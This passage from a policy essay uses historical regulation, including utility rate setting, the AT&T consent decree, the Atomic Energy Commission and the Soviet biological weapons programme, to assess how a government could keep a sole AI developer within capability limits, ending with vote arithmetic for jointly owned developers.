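For decades the evidence for the Averch–Johnson effect was weak. Dunkle Werner and Jarvis (2026), in *Rate of return regulation revisited*, provide a better estimate from price reviews of American electricity and gas utilities. They find that an extra percentage point of return on shareholders' money is associated with 2 to 4 percent more capital, and they estimate that excessive returns cost consumers about $7 billion a year. In their 2025 draft, most of that cost comes directly from the high returns and relatively little from unnecessary plant.

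Higher returns are associated with more plant in these data, the opposite of the pattern in the table. One plausible reason is that utilities can usually count on permission to raise prices when they build, so the simple $20 million arithmetic describes them better than the full model.

If the estimate carried over to AI, an extra percentage point of return would lead a developer with $100 billion of data centres to own $2 billion to $4 billion more. That is small in an industry whose total computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year. The effect is a good reason to set the return carefully, but it doesn't suggest that regulation alone would make a developer race ahead.

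### Price caps

A regulator can instead fix the company's prices for several years and let it keep whatever it saves. British regulators let prices rise each year by inflation minus a target called X. If inflation is 3 percent and X is 2, the company may raise its prices by 1 percent, and it profits if its costs rise more slowly than that.

Joskow (2014), in *Incentive Regulation in Theory and Practice*, describes the whole range of schemes with one formula:

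R = a + (1 − b)C.

Here R is the revenue the regulator allows, C is the company's actual cost, a is a fixed sum and b is the share of any saving that the company keeps. Under pure cost recovery a and b are both 0, so managers gain nothing by saving money. Under a price cap b is 1, so the company keeps every dollar it saves. That stronger incentive also leaves the company more profit, because the regulator doesn't know how cheaply the company could operate and has to set a price that would keep even an inefficient one solvent.

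For an AI developer, saving money largely means getting the same results from less compute. A price cap would therefore reward the developer for finding better algorithms, which would also let it train stronger models under a fixed compute cap. Regulating its rate of return would instead encourage it to buy more chips. Under either system, a regulator concerned with capabilities would need a separate limit on them.

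Price caps can also reduce quality, since a company whose revenue is fixed can profit by providing worse service. Studies of American telephone companies link price caps to higher productivity and more modern networks, but the results for service quality are mixed. An AI developer under a price cap would be tempted to cut safety testing because customers rarely see it. A government that paid a fixed fee for access to existing models would create the same temptation, so it would have to specify the safety work it was paying for.

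### The 1956 settlement with AT&T

The most informative case for AI is probably AT&T, which ran nearly the whole American telephone system for much of the twentieth century. In the mid-1950s it controlled 98 percent of long-distance facilities and 85 percent of local ones. Its local companies bought equipment from its manufacturer, Western Electric, which relied on inventions from AT&T's research arm, Bell Labs.

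In 1949 the Justice Department sued to separate Western Electric from AT&T and split it into three competing companies. The case ended in January 1956 with a *consent decree*, a settlement that a court can enforce. In exchange for keeping Western Electric, AT&T had to license its existing patents without charge and stay out of every business except telecommunications.

*How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2017) describes how the Defense Department helped AT&T get these terms. Bell Labs had worked on radar during the Second World War and later ran Sandia, a nuclear weapons laboratory. With the department's support, AT&T had the case frozen in 1952 because of the Korean War. The secretary of defense later wrote that splitting off Western Electric would be "contrary to the vital interests of our nation". The attorney general invited AT&T to propose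 concessions that would do it no real injury, and the decree broadly followed the company's list. In 1959, a congressional committee concluded that the decree was "devoid of merit".

Even so, the ban on other businesses lasted for a quarter of a century, and it did well on all three tests of credibility. AT&T could not have sold computers to the public in secret, competitors such as IBM had good reason to complain if it tried, and it needed a court's approval to change the decree. When AT&T agreed in 1982 to give up its local telephone companies, which held most of its assets, the settlement also freed it to enter computing. AT&T was also fighting a second antitrust suit, so it did not give them up only to end the ban, but a developer that could escape a limit only by giving up most of its assets would hesitate to try.

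### Bell Labs goes on inventing

The decree restricted what AT&T could sell, but Bell Labs kept growing. It employed 10,000 people in 1955 and 15,000 in 1965, while AT&T's revenue rose from $5.3 billion to $11 billion. Watzinger and colleagues estimate that AT&T's patenting fell only a little behind what they would have expected from the growth of other firms in the same fields. One reason is that regulation let AT&T earn a steady return, so it had little to gain from cutting research.

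The decree led Bell Labs to devote more of its research to telecommunications, but its researchers still made discoveries with much wider uses. In 1969 they created the Unix operating system. AT&T was not free to sell it as an ordinary computer company would, but licensed it cheaply to universities, and Unix became one of the most influential pieces of software ever written.

A similar rule might confine an AI developer to selling medical and educational services. That could limit its power over other industries, but it would be a poor substitute for a limit on training, because the developer could still build the strongest model it can. Bell Labs could focus on telephones because many problems in telephony are specialised, but an AI model good enough to design drugs and teach physics might also be good at designing its successor.

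The free licences also affected research outside the company. They covered 7,820 patents, 1.3 percent of all those in force in the United States, and 58 percent of these were used mainly outside telecommunications. Watzinger and colleagues compared each Bell patent with others from the same year and technical class that inventors had cited equally often before the lawsuit. Between 1955 and 1960, other companies cited the Bell patents 17 percent more than they otherwise would have. The increase was 32 percent for start-ups and individual inventors but about 6 percent for large, established companies.

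Patenting in the affected fields also rose by 25 percent over five years compared with similar fields. Nearly all the extra innovation took place outside telecommunications equipment. In that industry, newcomers could use Bell's inventions but had trouble selling their equipment, because AT&T's local companies bought from Western Electric and refused to connect telephones made by others.

This was good for the American economy, but a capability limit has the opposite purpose. A government that made a sole developer share its algorithms could help many others push capabilities. The risk would be smaller if the developer kept control of the chips, much as AT&T's control of the network held back competitors who had its patents.

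AT&T also adapted before the decree took effect. The free licences applied only to patents published before a cut-off date, and from the first half of 1955 the company appears to have delayed its pending patents so that they would be published after it. An AI developer that expected a limit on training would instead have a reason to speed up, and could try to finish its largest run before the limit began, unless the law also covered models already in training.

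### What AT&T held back

AT&T suppressed some technology when that suited it. In the early 1930s, a Bell Labs engineer named Clarence Hickman developed a way to record sound on magnetic tape, and his colleagues built an answering machine. According to Recording History's *AT&T's Response*, executives were horrified because they thought people would lose their sense of privacy if anyone could record a call. Gizmodo's *How Ma Bell Shelved the Future for 60 Years* reports that the company ordered Bell Labs to stop all research into magnetic storage. AT&T hid the work so well that the work came to light only in the 1990s, when the historian Mark Clark found Hickman's notebook in the archives.

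A monopoly's managers can therefore halt a promising line of research by giving an order. AT&T's managers did so to protect their existing business, a more extreme form of the monopolist's usual reluctance to replace its own products. The case is less encouraging about detection, since outsiders took about sixty years to learn what AT&T had been able to do. AT&T's decision also didn't prevent the technology from being developed elsewhere, because German engineers developed tape recorders in the same decade.

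AT&T also forbade customers to use other companies' devices, as Smithsonian Magazine notes. One of these was the Hush-A-Phone, a cup that snapped onto a telephone so that people nearby could not overhear the speaker. Its maker had sold more than 125,000 since 1921. In December 1948 the maker complained to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the national telephone regulator, that AT&T was threatening to cut off customers who used the device.

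The FCC accepted that the cup did no physical harm to the network but sided with AT&T, because the person at the other end might hear a quieter and less distinct voice. It did not decide until December 1955, more than four years after the final arguments. The D.C. Circuit overturned the decision the following November in *Hush-a-phone Corporation v. United States of America* (1956). The judges pointed out that customers could get much the same effect by cupping a hand around the mouthpiece, which nobody had proposed to ban.

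The court also noted that AT&T could sell a new device until the FCC told it to stop, while an outsider had to wait for permission, which the court called "inherently unfair". A capability limit would need to reverse that arrangement, so that the developer had to wait for permission and outsiders could test its models without it.

### Capture

The FCC's decision looks like *regulatory capture*, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. In the classic account, *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), George Stigler argued that industries commonly seek out regulation and shape it for their own benefit. If a lax rule is worth $1 billion a year to one company and costs 100 million households $10 each, the company will hire lawyers and most households will never hear about it. A capability limit would be even harder for the public to defend, because each person would have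 to weigh a slight increase in the risk of a catastrophe rather than a $10 loss.

The evidence from utilities is consistent with this but does not prove it. In their 2025 draft, Dunkle Werner and Jarvis estimate that the returns regulators approved were between one and five percentage points too high. Approved returns rose quickly when market interest rates rose but fell slowly when rates fell, partly because utilities put off their next price review when the existing terms suited them. Commissions that fully litigated a case tended to approve lower returns than those that did not.

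Utility commissions have few financial specialists, which could explain much of the same pattern. They often round the approved return to a whole number, even though a fraction of a point can be worth millions of dollars. Dunkle Werner and Jarvis can't separate the possible causes. Either problem would probably be worse with a sole AI developer, because both experts and auditors would depend on it.

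AT&T's most useful ally in government was the Defense Department, which was its customer rather than its regulator. A law that barred AI regulators from taking jobs with the developer would not stop an intelligence agency that relied on the developer's models from lobbying to raise the limit on capabilities.

Capture can also weaken over time. The FCC opened the telephone network to other companies' devices in 1968, and the Justice Department brought its second suit against AT&T in 1974. The Defense Department again wanted the government to drop the case, but this time it failed, and AT&T broke up in 1984. The breakup came 35 years after the first suit, which would be far too slow for AI.

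### Hiding what the company can do

An honest regulator can still lose control if it learns about the company mainly from the company's own results. *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives* (Weitzman, 1980) analyses planners who use this year's performance to set next year's target. A factory manager who does unusually well earns a bonus now but faces a harder target later. Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole note that managers in planned economies had long responded by producing less than they could, which economists call the *ratchet effect*.

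The same thing happens under price caps. Suppose a regulator resets an electricity company's prices every five years to match its actual costs, and the company could spend $25 million on a change that saves $10 million a year. If it makes the change at the start of the first year, it keeps $50 million in savings before the next reset. At the start of the fourth year, it would keep only $20 million, so it does better to wait until after the reset. Joskow reports that British companies appeared to cut costs most in the early years and to ease off as a review approached.

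An AI developer would face a ratchet if its compute cap fell whenever its algorithms improved. Suppose it finds a way to do the same work with a tenth of the compute but reports only a threefold gain. The regulator cuts the cap to a third of its previous level instead of a tenth, leaving the developer with 3.3 times as much effective compute as intended. An electricity company that delays a saving operates less efficiently in the meantime, but the AI developer could use its discovery internally from the first day. The ratchet might therefore lead the developer to hide its progress without slowing it much.

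Regulators can weaken the ratchet by promising not to use what they learn against the company. Joskow doubts that such a promise would always be credible, because American legal doctrine may prevent a commission from binding its successors. Regulators can also base each company's price on the costs of similar companies elsewhere, so that the company has less reason to hide its own savings. If there were only one frontier AI developer, regulators would have no similar company to compare it with.

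### How AI differs from electricity

Utility commissions mostly want their companies to supply more. They worry about blackouts and unserved customers, and they approve returns partly to attract money for new plants. An AI regulator that adopted their methods might find that those methods encourage investment much better than they stop it. When a commission approves too much, customers pay for a power station they didn't need. The commission can refuse such costs next time, but an AI regulator might be unable to undo the creation of a dangerous model.

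Utilities also change slowly enough for periodic reviews to work. A commission commonly uses one year's costs to set prices for the next three to five years. In that time, better algorithms could let a developer get many times more out of the compute allowed under a fixed cap, so a regulator that reviewed the cap on a utility's timetable would always be working from outdated figures.

AT&T never had just one authority to win over. It answered to state commissions as well as the FCC, and the courts and the Justice Department could step in when the FCC was too friendly. A sole AI developer might have fewer independent authorities above it, particularly if the government treated its work as a military secret. Even an independent court would have a harder job than the one that ruled in 1956 on the Hush-A-Phone, a cup that attached to a telephone. Those judges could understand the device without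 AT&T's help, but a court would need experts to decide whether a model had passed a capability limit.

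## What do state monopolies show?

A government that owns a monopoly can hold it back with an order, without price reviews or lawsuits. But the government also gains from whatever the monopoly builds, and it can make the work secret, so outsiders may never learn whether the monopoly obeyed.

The United States had a state monopoly over atomic energy after the Second World War, and the Soviet Union had one over biological weapons. Each had a rival abroad, so neither was fully a sole developer. But nobody else in either country could do the work, so both resemble a state AI project more than a telephone company does.

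The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created what Walker (2000), in *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946*, calls "a virtual government monopoly" of nuclear technology. A five-member Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) ran the monopoly, and a joint committee of Congress oversaw the AEC. A General Advisory Committee of scientists, chaired by Robert Oppenheimer, gave technical advice.

### The advice against the hydrogen bomb

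A hydrogen bomb uses an ordinary atomic bomb, which splits heavy atoms, to ignite deuterium, a cheap form of hydrogen. Its designers can make it more powerful by adding more deuterium. By 1949, American scientists had worked on the theory for seven years, but at low priority and with no practical result, according to the physicist Herbert York in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*. Then the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb, and several scientists and politicians began to press for a crash programme. The timing suggests that the hydrogen bomb had seemed less urgent while the United States had no rival, though the theory was also very hard.

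The AEC asked its advisers what to do. On October 30, 1949, the General Advisory Committee (1949) reported that a concerted effort had a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years. None of the eight members present wanted to make that effort. Six, including Oppenheimer, wrote that "a super bomb should never be produced". The other two, the physicists Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, wanted the United States to invite other countries to join a pledge not to build it.

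Fermi and Rabi thought the pledge could work even without inspectors. Nobody could be sure a bomb design worked without exploding one, and other countries could very probably detect the explosion. If the Soviet Union cheated, the United States could still retaliate with its atomic bombs. The pledge would therefore have done fairly well on detection and punishment. An AI developer would be harder to catch, because it can test a new model inside its own building.

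In November the AEC's chairman, David Lilienthal, sent President Truman a memorandum, *Development of a “Super” Bomb* (1949). The AEC usually decided for itself whether to develop a new weapon, but the commissioners thought this one too important to decide alone. Lilienthal, Sumner Pike and Henry Smyth opposed developing the bomb. Gordon Dean and Lewis Strauss wanted to approach the Soviet Union secretly about arms control and to build the bomb if that failed and the military agreed.

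In Congress, by contrast, members of the joint committee had just visited the laboratories at Berkeley and Los Alamos and come back wanting an immediate programme at the highest priority. Their chairman, Senator Brien McMahon, planned to convene the full committee within weeks. The legislature would not have restrained the developer, much as Stasavage's work on veto holders would predict.

### Would Moscow have believed a refusal?

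Smyth argued that a decision not to build the bomb would be "more easily reversed" than a decision to go ahead at full speed. That is a good reason for caution when the facts are uncertain. But a refusal might not have reassured anyone, because the United States could have reversed it at any time. Smyth wanted an early review of the decision if new talks on arms control failed.

In his *Letter to President Harry S Truman*, Strauss doubted that the Kremlin would believe an American promise, and he warned that reversing it later might look like "an affirmative statement of hostile intent". The second objection weakens the first. If going back on the promise would have provoked a crisis, the United States had something to lose by breaking it, and the Kremlin had some reason to take it seriously.

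On January 31, 1950, Truman announced in his *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb* (1950) that he had directed the AEC to continue work on all atomic weapons, including the hydrogen bomb, until there was a satisfactory plan for international control. He gave a narrower instruction in his letter to Lilienthal that day, now in the *Papers of Harry S Truman. President's Secretary's Files* (1950). There he told the AEC to find out whether the weapon was technically feasible, at a scale and pace it would set jointly with the Defense Department. The commissioners who had opposed the bomb therefore lost sole control over how fast to develop it.

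The paper behind Truman's directives, quoted in the National Security Council's *NSC 68*, raised the question of whether a study of the bomb's feasibility would prejudge "the more fundamental decisions" that came after it. The study almost had to prejudge them, because the only convincing way to show that the bomb would work was to build one and set it off. A limit on AI could fail in the same way if it let a developer investigate whether a stronger model would be dangerous, since the developer might have to train the model to find out.

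On November 1, 1952, the United States exploded its first large hydrogen device, which was about 1,000 times as powerful as the first atomic bombs. The Soviet Union tested a comparable bomb in November 1955.

### What restraint would have cost

York later tried to work out what would have happened if Truman had taken the advice and the Soviet Union had ignored his example. In his worst plausible case, the Soviet Union would still have tested its hydrogen bomb in 1955. The United States would have started its own crash programme in 1953, after detecting a smaller Soviet test that used some fusion fuel. With better computers and more theory, it would have had a hydrogen bomb between September 1955 and April 1956. A few months either way would not have mattered, because each side would have needed years to build a significant number.

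York considered a longer Soviet delay more likely, perhaps until 1957 or 1958, because Soviet scientists would have had less information without the American test in 1952. That test showed them that a much better design existed, and its fallout may have given them clues about how the design worked. York also saw a small chance that the leaders in power by then, Eisenhower and Khrushchev, would have agreed not to develop the weapon.

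York's reconstruction can't be tested, and he made it knowing how the real race had gone, whereas Truman's advisers had to guess. It still makes a strong case against assuming that a leader who pauses must lose. That case depends on the United States keeping its large stock of atomic bombs and being able to see what the other side was testing. A sole AI developer that stopped at a limit could have similar confidence that it would not lose to a secret challenger only if it had some way to notice one.

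The advisers also proposed less restraint than their language suggests. They wanted more uranium and plutonium, more atomic weapons for the battlefield, and research on "boosters", which use a little fusion fuel to make an atomic bomb more efficient. They supported new reactors that could produce tritium, a probable ingredient of the Super, but asked the AEC to make clear that the reactors were not a step towards it. York thought the booster work would very probably have led eventually to the ideas behind the hydrogen bomb.

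The refusal would therefore have become easier to reverse each year, as materials and knowledge accumulated. A fixed cap on AI training runs has the same weakness. But the advisers' plan gave the weapons laboratories plenty to do, so their staff would have had less reason to fight it.

Oppenheimer's advice later counted against him. The government took away his security clearance, and Time's *The Oppenheimer Case* includes an extract from the hearing in which his questioner pressed him on whether he had opposed only a crash programme. Oppenheimer conceded that the statement he signed had opposed the programme itself. He also said that the advisers had told the AEC their opposition could not be "unqualified and permanent", although their report had recorded a majority for an unqualified commitment. Advisers to a state AI project might reasonably conclude that recommending going ahead is safer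 for them.

### Promoting and regulating reactors

Congress opened atomic energy to private companies in 1954. The Atomic Energy Commission kept its weapons work and took on two new duties, to promote commercial nuclear power and to protect the public from its hazards. *History*, a short account by the commission's successor, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, describes the goal as ensuring safety without excessive requirements that would inhibit the industry's growth.

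The United States had little immediate need for nuclear power. Walker attributes the hurry to build reactors mostly to fear of falling behind Britain and the Soviet Union, and to a wish to show that atomic energy had peaceful uses. Utilities were cautious because they expected no quick profits. The AEC therefore badly wanted reactors it could present as evidence of progress, but it also had to decide whether each one was safe enough to build.

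In January 1956 a group of utilities applied to build a fast breeder reactor on Lake Erie, within 30 miles of both Detroit and Toledo. Engineers understood this advanced type less well than ordinary reactors. The AEC's panel of outside safety experts reported that there was "insufficient information" to assure that the reactor could run there without danger to the public.

The public learned of this by accident. In June, Strauss, by then the AEC's chairman, mentioned while defending his budget before Congress that he planned to attend the groundbreaking on August 8, though the AEC had not yet decided whether to grant the permit. The next day another commissioner, Thomas Murray, revealed what the safety panel had concluded. The AEC refused to give the report to the governor of Michigan and offered it to the joint committee only if the committee kept it confidential.

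On August 2 the commissioners voted three to one to approve construction, with Murray against. They called the permit "conditional", meaning that the utilities would have to settle the safety questions before running the reactor. Harold Vance, who voted for it, admitted that the AEC would not ordinarily issue a permit until it was satisfied about safety, but said that waiting might delay "a very important program".

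A regulator could apply this two-stage procedure to AI by letting a developer train a model and settling the safety questions before release. But refusing permission becomes much harder once the developer has spent billions of dollars on the model. Unlike an unfuelled reactor, a model may also be dangerous before it is released.

Congress responded in 1957, when the joint committee's chairman, Senator Clinton Anderson, proposed to establish the safety panel in law, publish its reports on licence applications and require public hearings on every reactor. The AEC opposed all three changes. Anderson attached them to a bill that the AEC badly wanted, and the AEC accepted the package. The bill provided $500 million of government insurance for each reactor, on top of the $60 million available from private insurers.

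Anderson's staff had also considered splitting the AEC in two but advised against it, mainly because a purely regulatory agency would struggle to recruit qualified people. A government with a single AI project would have the same difficulty staffing a separate regulator.

### The end of the Atomic Energy Commission

The conflict grew as reactors became larger. By the late 1960s the AEC's experts worried that if a large reactor lost its cooling water, the core could melt through the building meant to contain it. Safety therefore depended on the emergency cooling system, which engineers had hardly tested. But the AEC moved money from safety research on existing reactors to developing breeder reactors. An AI project could likewise move chips from safety work to its next model.

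In late 1970 and early 1971, researchers in Idaho finally ran small experiments. They heated a model core nine inches long, let the water escape through a break and injected emergency coolant. About 90 percent of the coolant flowed out through the break without reaching the core. The tests did not prove that real systems would fail, because a commercial reactor's core was 144 inches long and the designs differed in other ways, but nobody at the AEC had expected the result.

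The AEC was asking President Nixon to back the breeder reactor, and utilities were pressing it to issue licences faster. The AEC tried to keep the test results quiet and withheld them even from the joint committee, which it was legally required to keep "fully and currently informed". It then hurriedly issued temporary cooling standards. News of the tests got out anyway, and the AEC had to hold hearings that lasted 135 days and filled more than 22,000 pages. The final rule made small but important changes to the standards.

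In Walker's account, the AEC's staff often imposed requirements the industry disliked, and most radiation experts thought its best-known critics exaggerated. The agency lost public trust largely because people could not tell whether it was playing down a danger or accurately describing a small one. A state AI project that certified its own models would probably have the same problem, even when its models were safe.

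Courts and Congress eventually imposed changes that the AEC would not make itself. In July 1971 a federal appeals court ruled that the AEC's narrow reading of a new environmental law made "a mockery of the Act". The AEC's next chairman, James Schlesinger, accepted the ruling and told the industry to stop expecting the agency to defend its interests. On October 11, 1974, President Ford signed the law that split the AEC (Wellock and Boyle 2025, *Atomic Fission*). The Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over licensing in January 1975, and a separate agency took over research and development.

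The duties conflicted from the start, but separating them took 20 years. Some of the final pressure for the split came from people who wanted more reactors. Nixon, for example, had asked for a new agency that could speed up licensing during the energy crisis.

Walker, the new commission's historian, judges that its safety decisions were less likely to give way to the promotion of nuclear power. That seems right, but an independent regulator could still miss problems. In March 1979 a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, operators misread the signs, and about half of the reactor's core melted, though the containment building held.

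### A treaty broken in advance

Governments had much less success in restraining the Soviet biological weapons programme. After the United States gave up its biological weapons, Britain proposed a treaty against such weapons that would have banned research and provided for on-site inspections. American and Soviet negotiators deleted both provisions, according to *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg 2014).

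The resulting Biological Weapons Convention, which the Soviet Union signed in April 1972, banned developing, producing and stockpiling the weapons. According to the nonprofit NTI, it still has no formal system for verifying compliance. *Biological Weapons Convention*, a summary from the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), lists asking the Security Council to investigate as the remedy for a suspected breach. The Soviet Union had a veto on the Council.

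At the end of 1971, a few months before signing, the Soviet leadership approved a massive expansion of its programme. It then signed a promise that contradicted this earlier decision, so the breach was not a case of time inconsistency. An agreement designed only to guard against later temptation would miss this kind of breach. Inspectors of an AI developer would need to look for hidden projects on the first day, before trusting any baseline the developer declared.

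Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today’s Russia*, traces the program's expansion largely to two men. One was Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist who advised the Politburo, the country's highest decision-making body. He knew that Soviet genetics had fallen far behind the West's because Stalin and Khrushchev had for decades backed Trofim Lysenko, an agronomist who rejected genetics. Ovchinnikov argued that the Americans were likely to use genetic engineering to make new weapons and that the Soviet Union had to be able to do the same.

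Several scientists in the programme thought he cared little about the weapons and mainly wanted money and influence. He reportedly said, though the attribution may be wrong, that the party would not pay for ten new drugs, but "offer one weapon and you'll get full support."

The other man, General Yefim Smirnov, had directed the older weapons programme since the 1950s. By the late 1960s it was producing so little that, by one insider's account, the military had considered closing it. Genetic engineering gave Smirnov a reason to expand it instead.

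Nobody above them was well placed to object. Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, disliked thinking about military questions and left them to the defence ministry. The General Staff both judged how serious foreign threats were and decided which weapons the country needed to meet them. Military intelligence often exaggerated American strength, which helped win funding for favoured projects. The programme was so secret that very few officials knew it existed, even within the General Staff.

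These people did not need a market, and some may not have needed an enemy either. A state AI laboratory could likewise push capabilities because that was the easiest way to get its other research funded.

### Seventeen years of secrecy

The programme became enormous. The government founded Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation, to run much of the new work, while the ministries of defence, health and agriculture had their own facilities. Leitenberg counts 40 to 50 sites for research, development and production. At least seven or eight plants were ready to make thousands of tons of biological agents within a year if a major war seemed likely. Ken Alibek, a former first deputy chief of Biopreparat, recalls in his memoir *Biohazard* that nearly every important government institution played some part. FAS's *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* calls it by far the largest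 and most sophisticated such programme any nation had undertaken.

In 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and drifted over part of the city and six villages. The military closed the plant and moved production to Kazakhstan. Despite the size of the Soviet bioweapons program, other governments learned its full extent only when senior scientists defected in 1989 and 1992, according to *Bioweapons from Russia* in Issues in Science and Technology.

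The first of those defections came 17 years after the treaty opened for signature. If a defection was equally likely in any year, a crude estimate of the annual chance is 1 in 17, or about 6 percent. At that rate, a secret AI project that lasted two years would have about a 12 percent chance of exposure (1 − 0.94²), well below the 30 percent needed to deter a breach in the earlier illustration.

One defection is very little evidence, and Soviet scientists found it unusually hard to leave their country. Satellites and power meters would also reveal more about a large data centre than about a laboratory that could pass for a vaccine plant. Still, a project may stay secret even when thousands of people know part of it. Most of Biopreparat's staff, even its managers, were not cleared to know about the high-level decisions behind their work.

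### Orders that nobody carried out

Discovery did not stop the programme either. In March 1990, the United States and Britain formally asked the Soviet government to end it. Leitenberg reports that American and British leaders and officials pressed Mikhail Gorbachev and his foreign minister as many as fifteen times between May 1990 and July 1991. Gorbachev denied that the programme existed, though Politburo documents show that he knew about it.

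Gorbachev was losing control of the country by then, and his own military was lying to him. The United States and Britain also wanted other things from him, such as his agreement to German reunification, so they had a reason not to let one violation jeopardize the rest. A government that depended on a sole AI developer would be in a similar position.

Boris Yeltsin admitted to the programme in 1992 and promised to abolish it and dismiss the officers who had run it. He apparently thought a decree would be enough, but the officers kept their jobs. After more defections, Russia agreed in September 1992 to let foreign experts visit its military laboratories, but its negotiators dragged out talks on the arrangements until the talks ended in 1996. Three of the laboratories were still closed to outsiders in 2014.

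A state project may not stop when the head of government orders it to. Yeltsin had legal authority over the laboratories, but he did not follow up his order, and the people responsible for carrying it out did not want to. A president who ordered a state AI project to halt would need someone outside the project to confirm that its chips were idle.

Most of this history comes from closely related sources. Leitenberg and Zilinskas wrote the standard book on the subject, relying heavily on interviews with former Biopreparat scientists, and Russia has kept the documents about the original decision secret. The programme's existence and scale are well established, but the explanation of why Soviet leaders approved it is partly informed guesswork, as Zilinskas acknowledges.

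### An American halt that convinced few Soviets

The United States really did give up its offensive biological weapons programme. President Nixon ended it on November 25, 1969, before any treaty required him to. The government destroyed its stocks in front of American and foreign journalists and began turning former weapons buildings into cancer laboratories. In August 1972 it let four Soviet officials visit the buildings.

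The visitors did not seem impressed, and their leader, the Soviet health minister, complained that the visit had been superficial. The KGB, the Soviet security service, kept telling scientists in the weapons programme that the Americans were still working on weapons. Once it was clear that the old facilities had closed, the story became that the research had moved to universities and private companies. Finding a building empty cannot rule out weapons work elsewhere.

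American agencies had made matters worse. For years the FBI and the army had fed the Soviet Union false information about American chemical and biological weapons. Even after Nixon's announcement, they used a double agent to suggest that a secret programme was continuing. The White House found out in early 1971, and the operation ended by the middle of that year. Leitenberg concluded from his interviews that the operation did not affect the Soviet decision, but the American government had still undermined its own credibility.

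Some of the disbelief was probably convenient. Zilinskas thinks that the heads of Soviet intelligence must have had evidence that the American programme was over, but may not have passed it on. Smirnov's case for expansion was much stronger if the Americans were cheating. A rival that wants to build something has a motive to allege a breach, like the hostage holder in Williamson's warning. Inspectors who reported to several governments would have made such an allegation harder to sustain.

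The American halt appears to have lasted, and Soviet intelligence never found a site where secret work was going on. But the halt was an easy case, because the United States had concluded that the weapons had little military use and it already had nuclear weapons. Few governments would conclude that the most capable AI has little military use.

### The three tests applied

| Case | Who could see a breach | Who could punish it | How hard it was to repeal | Result |
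|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing to build the hydrogen bomb (proposed) | Other countries, once a bomb was tested | The Soviet Union, by building its own | Easy: a presidential order | Truman rejected the limit |
| The AEC's safety rules for reactors | AEC staff and its safety panel; Congress when someone told it | Congress and the courts | Easy: the AEC could make exceptions | Exceptions and concealment, then a split |
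| American halt on biological weapons | Visitors, at known sites only | Other countries, weakly | Easy until the treaty, harder afterwards | Held, but Soviet officials doubted it |
| Soviet promise under the treaty | Insiders | Nobody, in practice | No need to repeal it | Secret breach for about 20 years |

None of these limits passed all three tests. Only one held, mainly because the government no longer wanted what it had given up.

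We cannot estimate a success rate from four hand-picked cases. Historians write more about dramatic failures than about projects that a government quietly dropped, and a breach that nobody discovered would not appear in the table. Rivalry between the superpowers also affected every case, so a developer with no rival anywhere might behave better than these monopolies did.

The kind of limit also matters. A ban on exploding or stockpiling a weapon still allows research, and the biological weapons treaty allowed it deliberately. That made the treaty easier to sign, but it also let a laboratory do a great deal of preparation before it clearly broke the rules. The gap between research and product is even smaller in AI, because training a model to study it also produces a model the developer can use.

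### Dividing the work and paying for restraint

The AEC's history is a strong argument for having one body build a technology and another license it from the start. The regulator would still need its own experts and a right to the builder's test results. It would also need to answer to someone other than the minister responsible for the AI project, because a minister who oversaw both and wanted the project to succeed would have the same conflict of interest.

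In 1956, disclosure did more for safety than any of the safety panel's formal powers. The panel could only advise, but after Murray revealed its doubts, Congress passed a law making the panel's reports public. An equivalent rule for AI would require outside evaluators to send their findings to the legislature and the developer at the same time.

Reducing what the owner gains is harder when the owner is a state. A company's profits can go to someone else, but a government cannot easily give away a military advantage. It can more easily change what the people who work for it gain. Suppose a laboratory can get $100 million for building a stronger model and only $20 million for using existing models in medicine. Its director will find reasons why the country needs a stronger model. If both kinds of work brought in $60 million, the director could argue for whichever was more useful. Ovchinnikov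 might have had less reason to promote weapons if the Soviet government had been willing to fund genetics without them.

Compensation seems to have helped after the Soviet Union collapsed. American and European programmes paid to convert the facilities of Biopreparat and the agriculture ministry to civilian work. This gave foreigners access that fifteen high-level appeals had failed to secure, and let them confirm that the new work was legitimate. The defence ministry's laboratories stayed closed to them, but the comparison is imperfect because those sites were already more secret and their commanders had more power to refuse.

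Similarly, in its bargain with Anderson, the AEC accepted public hearings to get its insurance bill. A legislature could likewise make the fixed fee for existing models, suggested earlier, conditional on inspectors being free to enter at any time. This would fail if a defence ministry with a secret budget made up for the withheld fee.

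## Is a jointly owned developer easier to bind?

Joint ownership could make breaches of a capability limit easier to detect and the limit itself harder to repeal. A government that owned the only AI developer could lift the limit by giving an order. If several governments or companies owned the developer together, each could have its own people inside, and anyone planning a secret training run would have to hide it from all of them. If lifting the limit also required every owner's consent, one reluctant owner could keep it in place. These effects depend heavily on the voting rule and on how much the owners' views differ.

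### Counting votes

Suppose a developer has five owners, and each favours going past the limit with probability 0.7, independently of the others. The chance that at least three of them favour it is

10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ = 0.84.

Majority rule would therefore make the limit less safe than it would be under a single owner with the same views, who would lift it with probability 0.7. Majority voting amplifies whichever way the members lean. If each favoured pushing with probability 0.3, a majority would do so only 16 percent of the time. Requiring all five to agree protects the limit much better, because it cuts the chance of lifting it from 70 percent to 0.7⁵, or 17 percent.

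But the owners probably won't decide independently. They may read the same intelligence about a rival or hope for the same medical breakthrough. Suppose that half the time they decide separately, and the other half a shared event of this kind moves all five in the same direction, with a 70 percent chance that it moves them towards pushing capabilities.

| Votes needed to lift the limit | Owners decide separately | Shared event half the time | Owners always agree |
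|---|---|---|---|
| Three of five | 84% | 77% | 70% |
| Four of five | 53% | 61% | 70% |
| All five | 17% | 43% | 70% |

Requiring the owners to agree unanimously helps only if they sometimes disagree. If five allies own the developer and all fear the same country, they may restrain it little more than one of them would alone.

The owners can also vote again. If they held an independent vote every year, the chance that all five would agree to push capabilities at least once in five years would be 60 percent (1 − 0.832⁵). The real figure would be lower because governments mostly repeat last year's vote, but elections replace governments, and the side that wants to push needs to win only once. That side could also pay the last holdout to consent.

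### A veto that Britain gave up

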